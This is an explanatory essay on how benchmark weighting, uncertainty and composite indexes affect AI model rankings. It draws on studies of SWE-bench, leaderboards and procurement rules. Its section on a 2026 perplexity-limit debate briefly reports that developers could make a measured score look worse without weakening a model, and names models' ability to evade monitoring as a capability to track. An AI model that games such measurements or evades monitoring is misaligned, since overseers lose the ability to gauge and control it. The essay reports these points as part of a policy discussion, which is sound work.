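Benchmarks can give models different score levels and still agree on which model is better. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the best single ordering in each subject would agree with the benchmarks on 91.2 per cent of pairs of models. The best agent-designed test, by Grok 4.7, agreed on 74.9 per cent, about 25 points short of full agreement. Conflict between the benchmarks accounts for about nine of those points, and the other 16 come from the test itself.

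The choice of benchmarks affected which designer came first. Zhang and colleagues gave each test up to 100 points for reproducing the level, spread and order of the benchmark scores.

| Benchmarks counted | Best designer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | GPT-6 Astra | 22.8 |
| The six whose scores the designers could see | Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 |
| The eight whose scores they could not see | Grok 4.7 | 26.1 |
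| Eight with similar score levels | Claude Fable 5.1 | 33.5 |

Each designer made only one attempt, and the leaders on all 14 benchmarks were less than a point apart, so these changes in the lead are weak evidence about the designers' abilities. Grok's test had the highest agreement on pairs for all 14 benchmarks and for the eight with similar levels. The order of the models was easier to reproduce here than their scores.

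The study also compares equal weights with chosen ones. Grok adjusted its question weights to fit the few models it could test, and six of its 20 questions came to account for 93.9 per cent of the office-work score. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weights, Grok's tests for coding and office work matched the benchmark scores much better, while agreement on pairs hardly changed. Dawes had found the same weakness in weights fitted to small samples.

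### Changing the mix of questions

Most of the evidence on weights comes from averages over tasks, where the number of questions on a subject sets that subject's weight. The mix of subjects differs a lot between tests meant to measure the same thing. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the prompts in Chatbot Arena and more than half of the questions in MMLU, though people use both to measure general ability. In the Korean version of MMLU, 76.1 per cent of the questions are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

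The researchers labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and cultural focus, and ran 15 open-weight models on 32,954 of the English questions. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other, the median difference was 1.24 points. For each pair they calculated a profile gap, the average absolute difference across categories. The median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects, 5.02 across skills and 4.49 across cultural categories.

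A profile gap can never be smaller than the difference between the two models' equal-weight averages over the same categories. If one model is six points ahead in one subject and four behind in another, the average difference is one point and the profile gap is five. The profile gaps here were about four times as large as the differences in averages, which means that the models' advantages mostly cancelled out.

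Between science and the art and sports category, 29.5 per cent of model pairs changed order. The other 70.5 per cent kept the same order, so no weighting of those two subjects would reorder them. Kendall's tau is therefore about 0.41, well below the near-perfect agreement at which weights stop mattering.

Choosing questions for a specific use also changed the rankings. The researchers built tests for five applications and compared each with a general test that balanced the subjects. The top five models never exactly matched the general test's. For a legal chatbot, the top two swapped places. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same, but Mistral Small 3.2, which was outside the general top five, came third. The published lists give ranks without margins, so a buyer can't tell whether the new leader on the legal chatbot test is clearly better or only slightly ahead.

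### A measure of uneven performance

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single figure, Harmony, for how well a model's average represents its performance across a benchmark. They first sort the questions into k groups according to how similarly the model responds to them, using the probabilities it gives to possible answers. They then calculate

$$K_i=\exp\left(-\Big(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\Big)^2\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i$$

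Here wᵢ is the share of questions in group i, aᵢ is the model's accuracy on them, μ is its overall accuracy, and b is a scale that depends on the spread of the group accuracies. Kᵢ is close to 1 when group i's accuracy is near μ and close to 0 when it is far from μ. H is the entropy of the resulting shares. It measures how evenly they are spread and reaches 1 when they are all equal.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. Harmony varied more across models on benchmarks where its average was lower (the correlation between average and variance was −0.785). When they removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), but changed substantially, and often significantly, on PubMedQA (biomedical research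 questions).

However, the pruning formula removed as little as 5 per cent of the questions from benchmarks with high Harmony and up to 50 per cent from those with low Harmony. Removing more questions can by itself move a score further.

Harmony also doesn't directly measure how far new weights could move an average. Suppose a benchmark has three groups, with 90 per cent of the questions in one and 5 per cent in each of the others, and a model scores 80 on all three. Its average is 80 under any weights, but its Harmony is only 0.36, because the groups differ in size. If the groups are equal in size and the model scores 90, 80 and 70, its average can be anything from 70 to 90, yet its Harmony is 0.98. Scores of 82, 80 and 78 would give the same Harmony, because b grows with the spread. The range of the group accuracies is a better guide to how far reweighting could move a score.

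### How far the weights must move to change a winner

The flip weight used earlier for Systems A and J works for two standards. Huang extends the idea to any number of categories with the sign-flip radius, the smallest total change in the weights that erases the leader's advantage. If the current weights are π₀ and the first system leads by dₓ points in category x, the radius is

$$\rho=\min_{\pi}\sum_x|\pi_x-\pi_{0,x}|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_x\pi_x d_x\le 0$$

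where the new weights π can't be negative and must add up to 1. The cheapest change takes weight from the category where the leader is furthest ahead and gives it to the one where it is furthest behind. Suppose three categories have weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the leader is ahead by 10 and 2 points in the first two and behind by 6 in the third. Its overall lead is 2.8 points. Each percentage point of weight that moves from the first category to the third reduces this by 0.16, so 17.5 percentage points erase it. The radius is 0.35, because the sum counts the weight once where it leaves and once where it arrives. If the leader is ahead in every category, no weights can erase its lead and the radius is infinite.

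By the same calculation, Claude's lead over DeepSeek in the *MOREBENCH* scores is so narrow that moving three percentage points of weight from utilitarianism to contractarianism would put DeepSeek ahead.

Huang's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix real software faults. Its 500 problems come from 12 software projects, some of which supply many more problems than others. Huang compared the usual score with one that gives each project equal weight. Among 134 entries, the largest change in score was 12.0 points. Two entries tied for first on the usual score, at 79.2 per cent. With equal weights, an entry that had scored 78.8 took first place with 78.0, and one of the former leaders dropped to 76.8.

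Few of these changes are secure. Huang counted a comparison between two entries as resolved only if one led by at least two points and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs among the ten highest entries, five had a clear winner that didn't depend on the weights. One was precise enough to call but sensitive to the weights, and 39 were too close or too noisy to call. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for testing 45 pairs at once, none excluded zero.

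Giving small projects more weight adds noise, because a few problems then determine a large part of the score. The interval for the former leader's reweighted score runs from 69.0 to 83.3, about twice as wide as expected for an unweighted accuracy of 79.2 on 500 problems.

This noise can easily look like a real effect of the weights. In a simulation where one system was truly better in every category, a rule based only on the change in scores wrongly classified the result as dependent on the weights in 47 of 300 runs. A rule that accounted for uncertainty identified the stable winner 99.7 per cent of the time. Some of the reversals between science and art and sports may also be due to chance.

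In Huang's results for tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a large change in scores barely changed the ranking. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, instead of scoring single attempts, raised the scores of the four comparable systems by 17.7 to 20.4 points, so no lead changed by more than 2.7 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the four on success alone, but o4-mini overtook it once a dollar of cost per task counted as much as about five points of success.

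### Close rankings that are uncertain under any weights

If several models are equally good, the one that happens to suit the test questions best will come first, and its score will overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 benchmarks without changing any weights or answer keys.

To estimate how much the winner's score is overstated, the researchers imitated the selection of a winner. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 problems at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranked all 173 models in their snapshot on that sample. They recorded how far the sample's winner scored above its own result on the full test, and repeated this 5,000 times. They then averaged the excess and scaled it down, because a smaller sample is noisier than the full test. They also counted how often each model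 took each rank in these samples, and grouped models whose ranks overlapped.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2-bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
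| Tau2-bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |

The leading group had more than one model in 12 of the 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated overstatement is 0.90 points, and seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. The groups in the table use ranges of ranks that cover 80 per cent of each model's samples. With ranges that cover 95 per cent, the leading group on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 models to 24.

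Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's questions and scoring them again on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. More questions would also reduce the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many.

Xu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Huang about the top of SWE-bench Verified, but the two studies aren't independent because they use the same public records. Both imply that many arguments about weights at the top of a leaderboard are premature. If two systems can't be separated under the published weights, a reversal of their order under different weights means little. Adding another answer key doesn't help much, because every key is used to score the same questions.

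### Rankings that hold, and the missing comparison

Wider gaps between systems are more robust. Xu and colleagues could still divide the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified into 15 groups, so the test separates strong models from weak ones even though it can't identify the best. In Huang's analysis of DataAgentBench, which tests agents on questions about data, the top system stayed first when every dataset counted equally, although scores moved by up to 9.2 points. On the Open Agent leaderboard, weighting each benchmark equally moved scores by at most 2.7 points, and the order held in all 66 pairwise comparisons among the top 12 systems. However, the leaderboard publishes only totals, so Huang couldn't check how much the results depend on the particular questions.

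None of this evidence settles how much rankings change when current models are scored against standards that contradict each other. Kulshreshtha and colleagues swapped whole answer keys, but they scored human annotators, and one key had a known bias. Huang compared labels for the same outputs, but the agents were several generations old and one set of labels approximated the other. Zhang and colleagues tested recent models, but their conflicting references were different tasks. The subjects in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* were also different tasks, and a model can improve at art without getting worse at science.

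If two keys disagree on a share d of yes-or-no questions, switching keys can change one system's lead over another by as much as 2d, as it does for Systems A and B. But two systems that both follow P on every question where the keys disagree would lose the same number of points under Q, so the gap between them and their order would not change.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether answers from today's models match different standards or mostly the same one. The share of contested questions doesn't show this, but an evaluator who has kept the models' replies can check it for her own test by re-marking them with the second key.

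## Which decisions need a single number

Re-marking the replies with a second key shows an evaluator how much the choice of standard matters for the systems she tested, but she still has to decide whether to publish a single number or a profile of scores. Defenders of a single number point out that a hospital has to choose one system, so someone must rank the options. Defenders of profiles agree but reply that the right ranking depends on who is choosing.

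Both points can hold if the decision determines how the scores are combined. A buyer who knows how she will use a system can often work out a suitable way to combine its scores, which is seldom an equal-weight average.

### One standard, or several in known proportions

A clinic that follows one set of criteria needs only each system's accuracy under that set, and has no use for an average.

Other buyers need several standards, each for a known share of cases. Let sₖ be the share of cases to which standard k applies and aₖ the system's accuracy under it. For a case picked at random, the chance that the system is right is

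$$\text{expected accuracy}=\sum_k s_k a_k$$

For the earlier company with 70 per cent of its patients at clinics that use the NICE criteria, this gives 86 for A, 94 for B and 90 for C. If the shares are reversed, A gets 94 and B gets 86. The equal-weight average is the special case in which every standard applies equally often.

The calculation assumes that contested patients are equally common at both kinds of clinic. If they made up 30 per cent of patients at the NICE clinics instead of 20, A would be right about only 70 per cent of patients there. Its expected accuracy would fall from 86 to 79 per cent, while B's would stay at 94.

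If a test's mix of questions differs from the mix a buyer cares about, an evaluator can reweight the questions as well as the standards. Huang simulated four AI agents on unequal numbers of four kinds of task, then estimated their success on an equal mix. Reweighting the results to that mix cut the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points. However, if an agent has no results on a kind of task the buyer cares about, reweighting can't supply them.

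*Capability Indexes Methodology*, from the language model testing company Artificial Analysis, applies a similar idea to professions, weighting capabilities by how often each appears in a field's real tasks. Its finance and accounting index gives 30 per cent of the weight to multi-step office work, such as building spreadsheets, and 25 per cent to business knowledge.

Weighting by frequency is right only if all mistakes do equal harm. In the 30/70 example, A makes 14 mistakes per hundred patients, all at NICE clinics, and B makes six, all at the others. If a mistake at the other clinics did three times as much harm as one at a NICE clinic, B's six would count as 18 and A would be the better choice.

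### When every answer must satisfy every standard

A bank's letters to customers may have to meet the disclosure rules of two regulators, and a letter that meets one set doesn't make up for breaking the other. The bank therefore needs the joint accuracy, J, the share of replies that are correct under every standard.

Readers can't always work out J from the score profile. If a system's accuracies are a and b, it fails the first standard on a share 1 − a of the items and the second on a share 1 − b. At most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the replies fail at least one, so J is at least a + b − 1. It also can't be higher than either accuracy. Therefore

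$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

A scores 100 and 80 under the two standards, which fixes its joint accuracy, J, at 80. C scores 90 under both, so its J could be anything from 80 to 90. It is actually 80, because C never satisfies both standards on a contested question. On a test whose standards were compatible, another system could also score 90 under both but fail the same ten items each time, which would make its J 90.

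All three systems have a joint accuracy of 80, but ranking them by their lowest score would put C first. A buyer who needs every reply to satisfy both standards therefore shouldn't use the lowest score in place of joint accuracy. The range of possible joint accuracy also widens as the number of standards grows. A system that scores 90 under each of five standards has a joint accuracy between 50 and 90, and with ten standards it could be zero.

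Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes several tests with strict marking of this kind. One, GDP.pdf, tests how well models reason over long professional documents. It has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and a reply passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Suppose each task had exactly 13 criteria and a model met each one on 95 per cent of tasks. Its average over criteria would be 95 per cent, but its pass rate could be anywhere from 35 to 95 per cent, depending on how the failures were spread across tasks. If the failures were independent, the pass rate would be 51 per cent.

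In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. Completing one objective can therefore make up for missing another, but not for breaking a guardrail.

Joint accuracy is less helpful when the standards contradict each other. When the American and NICE criteria disagree about a patient, no yes-or-no diagnosis can satisfy both. A buyer who insists on both has to either choose which criteria apply or accept an answer that explains the conflict and write a new answer key for it.

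### When nobody knows which standard will apply

A hospital group may have to buy a system before it knows which criteria its new clinics will use. One cautious rule is to choose the system with the highest minimum score across the standards. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the system whose largest regret is smallest. A system's regret under a standard is the highest score any available system gets under that standard, minus the system's own score.

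If P and Q are the only possibilities, C is the best choice under both rules. Its lowest score is 90 and its largest regret is 10, while A and B each have a lowest score of 80 and a largest regret of 20. The two rules lead to different choices when the earlier standard T, which often differs from both P and Q, is also a possibility. The table adds System V, which copies T's answers.

| System | Under P | Under Q | Under T | Lowest score | Largest regret without V | Largest regret with V |
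|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| V | 70 | 50 | 100 | 50 | – | 50 |

Without V, the lowest-score rule picks A and minimax regret picks C. All three systems do badly under T, and regret counts only the part of a shortfall that the buyer could have avoided by choosing another system. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on which other systems are for sale. Once V is available, a score of 70 under T is much further below the best available score, and minimax regret ranks A above C, even though neither has changed and the buyer doesn't intend to buy V. The lowest-score rule doesn't have this problem, but its choice still depends entirely on the scores under T.

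The buyer can also assign a probability to each standard and use these probabilities in place of the known shares to calculate expected accuracy. With only P and Q, this favours A or B, depending on which standard is more likely. A buyer would choose C only if they preferred a certain ten mistakes per hundred patients to a gamble between none and 20. Equal probabilities give the equal-weight average again, which still depends on which standards are on the list.

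These probabilities measure how likely each standard is to be used, not how likely it is to be correct. A doctor may think that NICE has the worse definition of the illness and still be nearly certain that English clinics will follow it. If the group will learn which criteria apply before the first patient arrives, it may do better to negotiate a contract that lets it switch between A and B. It would then have the right answer for every patient under either set of criteria, which no single system does.

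### Following progress over time

Someone who wants to know whether AI systems are improving can use an average instead of picking one standard, as long as the questions, standards and weights stay fixed. The profile of scores under each standard should still appear beside the average. Suppose last year's version of a system made ten uncontested mistakes and split the contested questions evenly between P and Q, so it scored 80 under both. This year's version makes five uncontested mistakes and always sides with P where the standards disagree, so it scores 95 under P and 75 under Q. The average correctly rises from 80 to 85 because the system makes five fewer uncontested mistakes, but a NICE clinic that installed the update would get five more wrong diagnoses per hundred test cases.

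Unlike a plain average of accuracies, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates general ability from many benchmarks, has no clear unit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that its values are meaningful only for comparing models. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index began, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, so a ten-point gain would mean tasks about four times as long. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the spacing of such a scale depends on modelling assumptions. If so, the index is better evidence that one model is ahead of another than that progress has sped up.

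Epoch AI publishes each value with a 90 per cent credible interval (*Methodology*). The interval comes from fitting one statistical model to one collection of benchmark scores, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about which benchmarks to include.

### A current index and its weights

Public leaderboards have to list systems in some order, and many use a composite score. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

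| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Artificial Analysis describes the index as a "helpful synthesis" for comparing models, and warns that it may not apply to every use. The need to compare models is a reason to have an index, but it would justify weights of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent just as well as equal weights.

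The equal quarters also depend on how Artificial Analysis groups the evaluations. If all nine counted equally, knowledge work would have a third of the weight and each other category two-ninths. If they were grouped by format, the two Terminal-Bench tests, in which models carry out tasks through a command line, would alone have a quarter of the weight. Individual questions count unequally too. CritPt has 40 questions and HLE-Diamond has 1,000, but each test has 10 per cent of the weight, so one CritPt question counts 25 times as much as one HLE-Diamond question.

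The way a score is rescaled also affects its influence on the index, but this choice doesn't appear among the weights. AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs to produce an Elo rating, as used in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The score has a nominal weight of 15 per cent, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, on a scale of 0 to 100. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that gain without changing the nominal weight.

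The total can hide large differences between categories. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* records a snapshot in which Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. If knowledge work had a weight of 40 per cent and the other categories 20 per cent each, the total would be 29.0. A company that wants help with office work or physics would do better to read the relevant category score.

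### Tenders and legal thresholds

A public authority has to award most contracts to one bidder and be able to justify the result. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement requires authorities to publish the relative weight of each award criterion in advance, unless price alone decides. The weights don't have to be equal. Authorities can state them as ranges, and if objective reasons prevent them from setting weights, they must list the criteria in order of importance. An authority buying a diagnostic system could also set a minimum accuracy under the diagnostic criteria its clinics use, and apply the weighted score only to bids that reach it.

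Regulators need thresholds for a different purpose: to decide when a rule applies. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in setting accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and in classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Classifying a model this way gives a yes-or-no result, but such a result doesn't require a single measurement, since a rule can list several conditions and apply when a model meets any one of them.

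### Perplexity as a limit on AI

A dispute in late 2026 shows what can go wrong when one number sets a limit. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It is a single measure, not an average over several standards. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it to compare developers' progress. Pachocki also proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

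Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers obeyed it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

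Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage when a model learns to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model.

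Kaplan also argues that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of the first problem, a model that could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity because it never produces the letter Z. They still support a limit because even an incomplete one would slow development and developers could improve it later.

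Perplexity per token is hard to compare across developers because their models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

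Kaplan also wants to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's "other measurements" could include these. A limit that applied when any one measure crossed its threshold would still give a yes-or-no answer, and nobody would have to decide how many points of capability equal a point of evasion. But someone would still have to set each threshold, and false alarms would become more common. If each of three measures had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on how often they occurred together.

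### How people read ranges

One argument for single numbers is that ranges confuse people or make them distrust the result. Experiments on other kinds of information give some support to the worry about confusion and less to the worry about distrust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, using figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

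More information can also improve decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature. But in a study by Savelli and Joslyn (2013), some people who saw a range for the next day's high temperature mistook its two ends for the daytime high and night-time low.

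These experiments concern uncertainty about facts, such as tomorrow's temperature, not disagreement between answer keys, but people could misread a range of scores in a similar way. A buyer who sees "80 to 100" beside System A may assume that the true score is around 90, although A doesn't score 90 by either set of criteria. Naming the criteria beside each score makes that mistake less likely.
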